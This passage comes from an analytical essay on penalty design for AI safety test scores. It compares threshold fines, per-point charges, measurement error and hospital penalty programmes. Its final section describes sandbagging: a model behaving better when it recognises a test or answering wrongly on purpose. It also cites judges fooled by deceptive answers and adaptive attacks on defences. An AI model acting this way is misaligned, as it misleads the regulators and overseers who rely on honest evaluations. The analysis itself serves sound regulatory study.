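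Polinsky and Shavell explain why combining rare inspections with maximum fines stops working when one inspection detects breaches of every size, as a safety test does. If the regulator tests so rarely that deterring a one-point shortfall takes the maximum fine, it tests too rarely to deter a ten-point shortfall, because the fine cannot go any higher. They conclude that in such cases penalties should rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the worst breaches.

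### Developers that expect to fail

Once a developer has decided to pay a threshold fine, the fine also gives it no reason to keep its safety score from falling further. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) illustrates this with a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so "had just as well take $5,000". Economists call the incentive to choose a smaller offence over a larger one *marginal deterrence*.

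Under the €12 million fine, C stays at 80, and the fine gives it no reason to avoid a lower score. Filters use computing power and turn away some paying customers. If C could save €1 million a year by switching one off and dropping to 70, it would, because the fine would stay the same. Under the charge of €1 million per point, the same drop would add €10 million to its penalty.

However, marginal deterrence can leave small offences undeterred because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, a schedule that rises steeply may have to start very low. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study a regulator that monitors every level of an activity at the same rate. They conclude that penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. Applied to safety scores, this would justify a *tolerance margin*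 (a range just below the standard in which no penalty applies) even if the test were perfect.

### Prices, sanctions and what the regulator knows

The per-point charge works like a price. B can decide that 85 is good enough and pay for the rest. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, discusses whether the law should allow that. According to a summary on the website Living Economics, a price is a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden. Parking fines are close to prices because they rarely rise for repeat offenders, while penalties for drunk driving are sanctions and do rise.

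Cooter's choice between prices and sanctions depends on who has the information. Prices work well when officials know the harm an activity does and private parties know what they gain from it, especially if those gains vary a lot. Sanctions work well when the people involved already share a sensible standard of conduct. The penalty then jumps as soon as someone violates the standard, most people comply, and the exact size of the penalty matters less than where the standard is set.

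Any fine above €25 million brings all three developers to a score of 90, so a regulator that is sure of the standard needs only a rough idea of how large the fine should be. Polinsky and Shavell add that a fine well above the necessary amount doesn't cause excessive caution, because anyone can avoid it by complying, provided that the authorities make no mistakes. A regulator that uses a charge instead needs to know the harm per point but can ignore the developers' costs.

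Part of Cooter's case for prices clearly holds for AI, because developers know far more than officials about what a better score would cost them, and those costs probably differ widely. The case also requires officials to be able to estimate harm, which is doubtful because nobody has a good estimate of how much more harm to expect when a safety test score is one percentage point lower.

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) turns this kind of uncertainty into a formula. Weitzman considers a regulator that must act before it knows what compliance will cost, and that can either set a price or fix the quantity directly. In terms of safety scores, let *m* be how steeply the cost of the next point rises, *b* how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. Then:

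advantage of a price over a fixed quantity = σ² × (m − b) ÷ (2 × m²)

A price is better when *m* is larger than *b*. If the regulator misjudges costs, a price lets the score vary, while a fixed quantity lets spending vary, and it makes sense to fix whichever would do more damage by varying. When every missing point does €1 million of harm, the benefit of the next point never falls, so *b* is zero and a price is better. When all the harm depends on reaching 90, a small miss is very expensive and a fixed standard is better. (Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves, so it only indicates the direction in this second case.)

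A threshold fine fixes the safety score only if it is high enough to make every developer comply. A fine of €30 million is high enough, but at €6 million, two of the three developers pay the fine and stay at a score of 80.

### Practical reasons to prefer a threshold

A threshold gives every developer the same clear duty. Engineers know they have to reach 90, and customers can write "passes the national test" into a contract. Under the charge, B would have to estimate its own costs to work out that it should aim for 85, and the public might reasonably wonder whether a service with that score is legal.

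A threshold fine can also be cheaper to enforce. If the fine is large enough and everyone complies, the regulator never has to collect it and only has to check whether each score is above or below the threshold. Under the charge of €1 million per point, the regulator would bill B €5 million and C €8 million every year, and either could dispute the bill. However, a dispute over one point would then affect only €1 million, while at the threshold it could decide the whole €30 million fine.

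The case for a threshold is stronger when the harm has no price. Becker accepts that some crimes are so terrible that no payment could make up for them, and that fines alone can't work when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. If a test measured how often a model helped people make biological weapons, a regulator would largely have to invent a figure for the harm per missing point. It might reasonably require a very high score and suspend any model below it. But choosing a standard of 98 instead of 99 still implies that the extra point isn't worth what it would cost, even though the regulator never states a price.

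Thresholds also have a weakness that Polinsky and Shavell identify in all rules of this type. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still does, so it has no reason to limit the scale of its activity. Two chat services that score 90 both pay nothing, although one may have a hundred times as many users and give a hundred times as many harmful answers. A per-point charge that stops at 90 has the same weakness for services that score 90 or more. For services below 90, the regulator can multiply the charge by the number of users, so that larger services pay for the greater harm they do.

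### When people read a fine as a fee

Some people object to graduated fines because they seem to let people buy the right to break the rules. Becker quotes a cartoon in which a sign on a police car gives a 30-mile-an-hour limit and a $5 fine for every mile over it, and tells drivers to "pick out speed you can afford". Becker replies that every punishment is a price in this sense, and that a six-month sentence is the price, measured in time, of stealing a car.

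The best-known evidence that the difference matters comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and some parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. They withdrew it without explanation at the start of week 17.

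| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents reason to think a small payment was the worst they faced. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, which fits the idea that parents were testing the limits.

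The Haifa daycare fine in "A Fine Is a Price" was a threshold penalty, though the study is often cited as an argument against fines that work like prices. Parents paid 10 shekels whether they were ten minutes or an hour late. The fine was also small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and a parking fine of 75, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped lateness altogether.

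A French town got the opposite result with a graduated fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied the 32 after-school centres of Asnières-sur-Seine, which in January 2013 began charging late parents €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income. The town excused a family's first short delay unless the family was late again. It could also exclude the children of persistent offenders, but had not yet done so. Late pick-ups fell about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

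The 2012 estimate comes from only 11 of the centres, and there was no comparison group without the fine. The town had also consulted parents for a year and presented the fine as a matter of respect for staff, so the graduated schedule may explain only part of the effect. The average delay at those centres fell only from 14 minutes to 12.9, although charging by the quarter-hour ought to make delays shorter as well as rarer. The threat of exclusion may have mattered more than the schedule, because parents could no longer assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.

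*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Participants were paid in advance for a task, and anyone who failed to do it left extra work for a partner. Some faced no fine, some a low one and some a fine proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fine made selfish participants more reliable and generous ones less so. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the generous participants complied more, apparently because they could no longer see it as compensation.

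Regulatory fines usually go to the state, not the victims, so by this account developers should be less likely to see them as the price of a service. The three-developer model already assumes the worst case, in which A, B and C care only about money. The danger is greatest with developers that would have done more than the fine requires, out of concern for safety or their reputation, but might do less once a small payment seemed to settle the matter. A regulator can reduce this danger under either design by reserving a further penalty, such as suspension for repeated breaches.

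### Minimums that lower safety

A weak standard can reduce safety even if every firm complies with it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms that build a product in sequence. A "generalist" develops a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Both can invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety and enforces it so strictly that a firm must comply or leave the market.

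In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation, for a final level of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then add nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4 alone. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the generalist's profit rises slightly to 0.2 and the specialist's drops to 0.04. Without the minimum, the generalist wouldn't profit from adding nothing, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and both firms would share much less revenue.

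Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model there is always a weak minimum on the specialist that backfires, for any division of revenue that gives each firm a share. They also show that a minimum at or above the level the firms would reach without it can't backfire. In an example with three specialists, in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, a minimum on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

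Minimums on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could agree to these levels without a law, but the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting back after the generalist had invested. A legal minimum makes the specialist's commitment credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

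The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product, and on the generalist knowing that the specialist will make up any difference. A graduated penalty weakens the second condition, but only if the charge is low. In the example with a minimum of 0.4, charging the specialist 0.05 per unit of shortfall would leave safety at 0.5. At 0.1 per unit, the generalist would cut its contribution to 0.1 and safety would fall to 0.4, as it does under the strict minimum. Changing the penalty's shape is therefore a less reliable remedy than setting a standard for the generalist as well.

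## Measurement error and wrongly imposed penalties

The three-developer example treated every score as exact, but a real score varies slightly with the questions the tester happens to draw. Because of this variation, a service close to the standard can be fined even though it meets the standard, or cleared even though it doesn't.

### A pass mark of 90% on 1,000 questions

A service's *true score*, *q*, is the share of harmless answers it would give if the tester could ask every possible question. A test of *n* random questions only estimates it. The typical size of the random error is the *standard error*:

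σ = √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n)

For a true score of 90% and 1,000 questions, the standard error σ is 0.95 percentage points. About two-thirds of measured scores are within one standard error of the true score, and about 95% are within two.

| True score | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 13% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |
| 91% | 88% | almost 100% |
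| 92% | 99% | almost 100% |

A service at 91% therefore fails about 12% of the time, and one at 89% passes about 17% of the time. The last column applies to a developer that runs five independent tests and reports only the best. With five attempts, a service with a true score of about 88.8% has an even chance of passing, so a rule that doesn't limit attempts has a lower standard in practice than on paper.

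Requiring a service to pass several tests together makes wrongly imposed penalties more likely. Suppose a service is one percentage point better than China's standard requires on all four of its measures, two for harmless answers and two for refusals. If the errors are independent, the service will fail at least one measure about 45% of the time. Scoring each subject separately makes this worse because each score is based on fewer questions. A service with a true score of 93% in each of ten subjects, tested with 100 questions per subject, would score below 90% in at least one subject about 60% of the time.

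Quadrupling the test to 4,000 questions halves the standard error and lowers the failure rate of the service at 91% to about 1%. The extra questions have to test different ideas from the old ones. If a test of 1,000 questions consists of 50 ideas, each reworded 20 times, and answers to the same idea have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 2.1 points, the same as for about 200 unrelated questions.

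### What error does to a threshold fine

Error turns the cliff in a threshold penalty into a slope. With a fine *F* and a standard *T*, a service with true score *q* can expect to pay, on average:

F × Φ((T − q) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that the random error pushes the measured score below the standard. One more point of true safety then saves the developer about:

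F × φ((q − T) ÷ σ) ÷ σ

The symbol φ is the height of the normal bell curve, which is 0.399 at its centre and 0.054 two standard errors away. For a fine of €12 million and a standard error of 0.95 points, an extra point is worth €5.0 million at the standard, €3.1 million one standard error away, €0.7 million two standard errors away and less than €0.1 million three standard errors away. Random error thus gives a threshold fine some of the smoothness of a graduated one, but only within about two points of the standard.

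The three developers from the earlier example, which all start at 80, respond differently to this slope. The figures here use a standard error of 0.95 at every score. Developer A used to stop at 90, but that would now leave it with an even chance of a fine, so it goes on to about 92 and spends €3.6 million instead of €2.5 million. Developer B used to spend €10 million to avoid the €12 million fine. Its best plan for passing is now to aim for 91.2, which costs €12.6 million and still leaves a 10% chance of the fine, for an expected total of €13.8 million. B does better by staying at 80 and paying the fine. The regulator would have to raise the fine to about €14 million to make B try to pass again.

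Under the same fine, error therefore leads one developer to exceed the standard and another to give up on meeting it. Total spending and harm rise from €22.5 million to €23.6 million.

Polinsky and Shavell explain part of this result. Clearing guilty firms and punishing innocent ones both weaken deterrence, because each reduces how much a firm can lower its expected fine by complying. A service that improves from 89% to 91% cuts its chance of failing from 83% to 12%, so its expected fine falls by only 71% of the full fine, or €8.5 million if the full fine is €12 million.

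Both developers are also worse off, A by €1.3 million and B by €2 million. This agrees with CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), which found that more uncertainty harms firms when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. A safety test meets this condition because services with larger shortfalls fail it more often.

### Over-compliance, under-compliance and the starting point of the penalty

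Whether error leads to too much caution or too little depends on how large the penalty is for a very small breach. In their working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) study firms that don't know exactly where a court will draw the line. They note that errors in measuring a firm's conduct affect its incentives in the same way.

They compare two rules. Under "full damages", a firm that crosses the line pays for all the harm it does, so the penalty jumps at the line and then rises. Under "incremental damages", it pays only for the harm beyond what the law allows, so the penalty starts from zero. Suppose a firm is behaving in the way that is best for society. Let *p* be its chance of being held liable, *p′* the rate at which that chance grows as it becomes less careful, *L* the harm it does and *L′* the harm from a little less care. Under full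 damages, its gain from being slightly less careful is:

(1 − p) × L′ − p′ × L

The first term makes the firm less careful, because it has some chance of escaping liability and so ignores part of the extra harm. The second makes it more careful, because each improvement lowers its chance of having to pay for all the harm. Either term can be larger. Under incremental damages the second term disappears, and error can only lead to under-compliance.

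The usual correction for imperfect enforcement, dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, is right only for a penalty that starts from zero. For a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell derive L′ ÷ p′, the change in harm per point divided by the change in the chance of punishment per point. If each missing point does €1 million of harm, the fine is €2.4 million at a standard of 90.

This formula accounts only for small changes in conduct, but a developer can also give up altogether. For a fourth developer, D, the tenth point of improvement costs €1 million and prevents €1 million of harm, so 90 is the right score. Reaching 90 costs D €5 million in total, and it would rather pay a €2.4 million fine. D complies only if the fine is at least about €7 million, and at €7 million it overshoots to 91.3. The regulator could bring D back to 90 by lowering the standard to about 88.6. Calfee and Craswell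 also suggest moving the standard, but a regulator would need to know D's costs to set it correctly, and the same standard would be wrong for A.

Under a graduated penalty of *k* per missing point, which stops at zero once the measured score reaches the standard, one more point of true safety saves:

k × Φ((T − q) ÷ σ)

A service well below the standard saves the full charge for each point it gains. At the standard, it saves only half on average, because half of its tests score above 90, where no charge applies. With a charge of €1 million per point, B and C are far enough below 90 to behave exactly as they did without error. A still chooses 90, since its tenth point costs €0.5 million, no more than it saves, and the total for the three stays at €19 million. D stops at about 88.9, the mild under-compliance that the theory predicts.

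Wrongly imposed penalties are also much smaller under the charge. A service with a true score of 91% can expect to pay less than €0.1 million a year, compared with about €1.5 million under the €12 million threshold fine.

Calfee and Craswell describe how to remove the remaining distortion by paying firms for exceeding the standard at the same rate as they are charged for falling short, so that high and low errors cancel out. The one drawback they see is that every firm would have to come to court to collect or pay. This matters less for safety scores, because the tester measures every service anyway. The state can also avoid paying bonuses. Adding the same lump sum to every firm's bill leaves incentives unchanged, so a regulator could instead charge for every point below 100. This makes sense if points above 90 also prevent harm; otherwise, A would waste money raising its score toward 100.

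### Rare and very harsh penalties

Random error can also be an argument for a threshold. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 and published in 1999, the economist James Mirrlees considered an employer who sees only the noisy results of a worker's effort. Paying by results motivates the worker but also makes them bear the cost of bad luck. Mirrlees showed that, when the errors follow a normal distribution, an employer who pays a fixed wage and imposes a very severe penalty for extremely bad results can do almost as well as one who observes effort directly.

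This works because a very low score is much better evidence than a slightly low one. A service with a true score of 88 is about twice as likely as one with a true score of 90 to get a measured score below 90, but about 900 times as likely to get one below 86.2. A regulator that punishes only very low scores will almost never punish the service at 90.

The table shows what this would require for a safety score. In every row, a service scoring 90 has the same incentive to keep its score from falling, €1 million per point.

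| The regulator fines scores below | Chance that a service at 90 is fined | Fine required | Average cost to a service at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0 | 50% | €2.4 million | €1.2 million |
| 88.1 | 2.3% | €18 million | €0.4 million |
| 87.15 | 1 in 740 | €214 million | €0.3 million |
| 86.2 | 1 in 32,000 | €7.1 billion | €0.2 million |

Moving the cut-off down by two standard errors removes two-thirds of the cost of mistakes and requires a fine that a large developer could pay. Moving it further removes little more of that cost and requires enormous fines, the largest of which is almost twelve times the EU's maximum for a provider with €20 billion in turnover.

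The scheme also depends on knowing how often extreme errors occur. Suppose one test in 1,000 goes badly wrong, for example because a software fault marks good answers as harmful. A blameless service would pay €7.1 billion once in 1,000 tests, or an average of €7.1 million per test. Under a charge of €1 million per point, the same fault would cost the service an average of €20,000 per test if it took 20 points off the score.

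Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave another reply in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). Mirrlees's worker acts once, but most people can see how they are doing and adjust. A regulator might ask a service 100 questions a month for ten months and require 900 harmless answers in total. A service with 850 after nine months would need only 50 more, so it could switch off its filters for the last month. A service with 790 couldn't reach 900 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to try either.

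A penalty that changes by the same amount for every answer avoids this, because the next answer counts as much after a good month as after a bad one. Holmström and Milgrom prove that this linear scheme is optimal under certain assumptions, including steadily accumulating random errors and a constant attitude to risk. A service that its developer updates all year, while running its own tests, is closer to their case, whereas a single surprise test of a finished model is closer to Mirrlees's. Their result also favours a charge that runs along the whole scale over one that stops at 90, which would leave the service with 850 harmless answers little reason to try.

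### Errors that more questions do not cure

Random error shrinks as a test gets longer. Bias, an error that pushes scores in the same direction every time, doesn't.

Some bias comes from the choice of prompts. Under China's standard, the assessor freely chooses the subjects of 870 of the 2,000 questions in the bank. Suppose a service gives harmless answers to 80% of the questions about political risks and 95% of all others. If the bank contains only the minimum of 400 political questions, the service scores 92% on it. If all 870 free questions are political too, the service scores 85.5%. Both banks follow the rules, but the scores differ by almost seven standard errors. Asking more questions from the same bank would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

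Automated graders can create bias of a similar size. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Francisco Eiras and colleagues tested language models that developers use to judge whether answers are safe. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge rated safe rose by up to 24 percentage points. When harmful answers were written to deceive the judges, some judges rated all of them safe.

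Much smaller faults are enough to reverse a verdict. If a grader misses 30% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a service with a true score of 88% will average a measured score of 90.7%. It passes a 1,000-question test about 80% of the time, compared with 3% under a perfect grader. With 10,000 questions it passes 99% of the time, so the longer test makes the wrong result almost certain. The regulator can correct the score if people recheck enough answers to estimate both error rates:

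true score = (measured score − share of harmful answers missed) ÷ (1 − share missed − share wrongly flagged)

Here the corrected score is (90.7% − 30%) ÷ 69%, or 88%. The correction fails if a developer's answers differ in style from the ones people rechecked.

Leaked test questions also raise scores, even if nobody meant to cheat, because models learn from text across the internet. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, examined a popular programming test. Given only a bug's description, without access to the code, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time. For projects outside the test, the figure was at most 53%, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the answers. On a safety test, a service that handled 300 leaked questions perfectly and gave harmless answers to 87% of the other 700 would score 90.9%.

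The largest errors probably come from weak *elicitation*, when testers don't try hard enough to draw out the behaviour they are looking for. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12.

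No penalty schedule corrects for bias. If a test adds five points to every score, a standard of 90 becomes a standard of 85, whether the penalty is a fixed fine or a charge per point. The type of penalty matters more when the bias differs between services. A two-point disadvantage costs a developer €2 million under a charge of €1 million per point, but under a threshold it costs either nothing or the entire fine, depending on whether it moves the developer's score below the threshold.

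### Who bears the doubt

A regulator can't remove random error, but it can choose whether services or the public bear more of the risk. With a tolerance margin, it might fine only services that score below 88.4%, so that a service exactly at the 90% standard has less than a 5% chance of a fine. The regulator then needs strong evidence that a service's true score is below 90% before fining it. If it would rather protect the public, it can require a score of 91.6%, so that a service exactly at the standard has about a 5% chance of passing. A service then passes only if there is strong evidence that its true score is above 90%.

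| Rule | Fails at true score of 88% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score must reach 90% | 97% | 83% | 47% | 12% | 1% |
| Score must reach 88.4% | 63% | 25% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Score must reach 91.6% | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 73% | 30% |

The lenient rule is better suited to fines, and the strict one to launch approvals and trigger thresholds, where Anthropic and OpenAI have already chosen the stricter reading when their own results were unclear.

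A margin changes the score at which the penalty begins, but the penalty still jumps suddenly at that score. Developers soon learn that it begins at 88.4%, and some will aim for that. A margin defined in standard errors also gives developers more protection on tests with fewer questions. This is fair to them but gives them a reason to prefer short tests, so a regulator that uses such a margin should set the number of questions itself.

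Averaging several tests reduces measurement error, as adding questions does. The mean of four quarterly tests has a standard error of about 0.47 points, half that of a single test. However, each test may cover a different version of the model. If a service scores 92 in three quarters and then drops to 84 after a bad update, its average is still 90. A regulator that averages scores for fines would therefore need a separate way to act quickly on a sudden fall.

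Retests are useful if the rules for them are fixed in advance. Letting a developer retake the test once and keep the better result reduces wrongful failures but increases wrongful passes. A service at 91% fails under 2% of the time instead of 12%, but one at 89% passes 31% of the time instead of 17%. Combining the results of two tests for every service reduces both errors. Over 2,000 questions, a service at 91% fails about 5% of the time and one at 89% passes about 8% of the time. The developer must also report every attempt, or the best-of-five calculation applies again.

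All of these remedies work well with a graduated penalty. A service that meets the standard will almost never pay a charge that starts at 88.4 and rises from zero, and will pay very little when it does.

### Two penalty schemes for American hospitals

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has applied both threshold and graduated penalties to the same hospitals for more than a decade. The threshold penalty is for infections and injuries that patients acquire in hospital. Hospitals that score worse than 75% of their peers lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year, according to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, a page from CMS, the agency in charge. The Virginia Department of Health says this penalty will continue in fiscal 2027. The graduated penalty, of up to 3%, applies to hospitals whose patients return to hospital within 30 days more often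 than expected.

In a 2019 *BMJ* study of the threshold penalty, Ravi Sankaran and co-authors compared hospitals just above and just below the cut-off in the scheme's first year. These hospitals are nearly alike, so any later difference between them should come from the penalty. The data covered more than 15 million hospital episodes and 708 penalized hospitals. Penalized hospitals went on to have 0.16 fewer of the targeted conditions per 1,000 episodes, but the plausible range ran from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more, so the change could easily be due to chance. Readmissions and deaths didn't change significantly either.

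This is good evidence that receiving the penalty had little effect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the threat of a penalty, because hospitals on both sides of the cut-off faced the same threat the next year. Their incentives were almost identical, as they would be for services at 89.9% and 90.1%.

Studies of the scheme as a whole have reached different conclusions. In *Changes in Hospital Acquired Conditions and Mortality* (2019), Arntson, Dimick and colleagues found that the targeted conditions fell faster after the government announced the scheme but deaths did not, so the faster fall may partly reflect changes in what hospitals reported. In *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (2025), Gai compared infections after two targeted operations with infections after other operations and found no effect. However, Gai's main analysis covers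 only the first year of penalties and uses billing records, which identify infections poorly. Gai also describes a 2024 study by Wood and colleagues that found significant reductions across 2,896 hospitals but had little data from before the scheme.

There is stronger evidence that the threshold sorts hospitals badly. AHA's *HACcidental Penalties* (2018) reports that only 40.6% of the 768 hospitals penalized in 2017 had scores statistically different from the cut-off. The American Hospital Association is the industry's lobby group, and it co-wrote the study the paper describes. The other 59.4% were not necessarily penalized by mistake. A service that scores 89% on 1,000 questions isn't statistically different from a 90% standard, but it is still more likely than not to be below it. However, the 59.4% lost the same percentage as the worst hospitals in the country.

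The choice of measure mattered even more than chance. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) scored one set of data from 1,704 hospitals with the official methods of four successive years. Each method penalized 426 hospitals, but only 15% were penalized under all four. Between the 2017 and 2018 methods, the weight that one safety index gave to accidental cuts during surgery fell from 38% to under 1%. Many hospitals moved far up or down the ranking, so a tolerance margin would not have helped them. About 60% of the penalized hospitals in the sample had no infection data, so their scores depended entirely on that index, which probably makes the instability look worse than it was for other hospitals.

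The graduated scheme also makes many mistakes. In *Luck of the draw*, Wilcock, Joshi and colleagues (2021) simulated fiscal 2015 1,000 times for each of 3,130 hospitals, varying only which patients came in and which happened to return. A hospital that had avoided a penalty had a 23% chance of receiving one in a simulated year, and a penalized hospital had a 21% chance of avoiding one. *Misclassification of Hospital Performance Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimated that the scheme wrongly penalized 10% to 12% of hospitals in fiscal 2019 and wrongly spared 13% to 21%, depending on the illness.

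Part of the reason is that a hospital pays a penalty if its readmissions are higher than expected for any one of the targeted conditions. There were five conditions in 2015, so if errors were independent across them, an exactly average hospital would have had a 97% chance of higher-than-expected readmissions for at least one. Wilcock and colleagues estimate that 76% of all hospitals received a penalty that year.

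Graduated penalties are meant to limit the cost of such mistakes, but in simulations they only partly did. Penalties caused by chance alone averaged 0.57% of Medicare payments, compared with the fixed 1% under the threshold scheme. Readmission rates at small hospitals vary widely by chance, even over the three years of data that the graduated scheme uses. Because the penalty is proportional to the measured shortfall, large errors still produce large penalties. Wilcock and colleagues suggest measuring over longer periods, or reducing penalties where the measured rate is more uncertain. *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 70.1% of hospitals face a penalty below 1% in fiscal 2026.

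The scheme also has an error that more data would not correct. It counts only patients in traditional Medicare, and healthier patients tend to choose private plans, called Medicare Advantage. Where private plans are popular, hospitals are therefore scored on sicker patients, whose records don't fully show how sick they are. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimate that correcting for this would shift $284 million to $297 million in penalties between hospitals each year, more than half of the total. They control for several hospital characteristics, but their estimate assumes that the remaining differences between hospitals reflect sicker patients and not worse care.

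Error also makes it harder to tell whether a penalty works. A hospital that had an unlucky year will usually do better the next year without changing anything, just as a service with a true score of 90% that happens to score 88% will probably score higher on its next test. According to *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, early studies credited the graduated scheme with reducing readmissions, but later ones attributed part of the fall to this effect and to changes in how hospitals record diagnoses.

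Sankaran and co-authors proposed replacing the threshold penalty with a graduated one like the readmissions scheme's. Comparing the two programmes can't show whether this would improve care, because they measure different things and penalize very different shares of hospitals. A graduated penalty would at least stop a hospital just past the cut-off from losing the same 1% as the worst performer, but the readmissions results suggest that Medicare would also need to measure the conditions more reliably.

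## Sandbagging and other ways to shade a score

Some scores are *shaded*, meaning that someone has deliberately moved the reported score away from the true one. A developer that pays €12 million at 89.9% and nothing at 90.1% will look for the cheapest way to gain the missing points, which may be to change the test result rather than the model.

Developers gain by inflating safety scores, because a high score spares them a penalty. But they gain by keeping capability scores low, because a high score, for example on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, can cross a threshold that triggers extra duties. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. The developer can arrange it, or the model can do it without the developer's knowledge.

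| Who shades | Safety score too high | Capability score too low |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Picks favourable questions or reports only the best result | Tests weakly and stops early |
| The model | Behaves better when it recognises a test | Gives wrong answers on purpose |

Inflating a safety score usually takes some work, but a developer can save money by sandbagging, because a weak test is cheaper than a thorough one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools it gave to a leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A developer that skipped this work would have reported the lower score without making a false statement.

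### How far developers shade under each penalty

Suppose that shading a safety score by *m* points costs a developer:

m² ÷ 2 (in millions of euros)

The first point is easy to gain because a developer can often get it by making favourable but defensible choices about the test. Later points require choices that are harder to defend and more likely to be discovered.

With a standard of 90 and a threshold fine of €12 million, shading a score by m points costs less than the fine whenever m² ÷ 2 is less than 12, so a developer will shade by up to √24, or about 4.9 points. Every developer with a true score between 85.1 and 90 therefore reports exactly 90. Those below 85.1 report honestly, because shading enough to reach 90 would cost more than the fine, and shading by less wouldn't reduce it.

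Under a charge of €1 million per missing point, each shaded point saves €1 million, and the next one costs €*m* million. Every developer below 90 therefore shades its score by one point, or by less if that is enough to reach 90. A developer at 89.5 reports 90, one at 87 reports 88, and one at 80 reports 81.

The table compares the two penalties for ten developers whose true scores lie evenly between 80 and 90.

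| | Threshold fine of €12m | Charge of €1m per point |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any developer shades | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Developers that shade | 4.9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Developers below 90 that report 90 | 4.9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total shading | 12 points | 9.5 points |
| Money spent on shading | €19.6m | €4.7m |
| Penalties avoided | €58.8m | €9.5m |

If each missing point does €1 million of harm, €12 million of harm is hidden under the threshold and €9.5 million under the charge. That difference is small and can reverse. With twenty developers spread between 70 and 90, the threshold still produces 12 points of shading, because none of the added developers is close enough to reach it by shading, but the charge produces 19.5. The charge's main advantage is that no single score is far wrong. A regulator can still see from the reports which developers are worst, whereas the threshold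 makes a service at 85.2 look the same as one at 90.

If every developer shades by one point, the regulator can subtract that point, at least for reports below 90. This fails when some developers can shade more easily than others. A developer that can shade at a third of the usual cost does so by three points under the charge, so with a true score of 84 it reports 87, the same as an ordinary developer whose true score is 86. Under the threshold fine, it could hide a shortfall of almost 8.5 points.

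The same calculation applies to sandbagging. If the duties above a capability trigger cost €50 million, a developer will understate its score by up to 10 points to avoid them. Splitting the duties across several triggers would leave developers less to gain from sandbagging at each one.

### When developers can improve and shade at once

Developers A, B and C from the earlier example all start at 80, and improvement costs A the least and C the most. Once they can also shade their scores, each splits the work between improvement and shading so that the last point of each costs the same. The totals below count safety spending, remaining harm and the money wasted on shading.

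| Penalty | True scores of A, B and C | Reported scores | Total without shading (€m) | Total with shading (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1m per missing point | 89.5, 85, 82 | 90, 86, 83 | 19 | 20.4 |
| Threshold fine of €12m | 89.5, 88.3, 80 | 90, 90, 80 | 22.5 | 22.9 |
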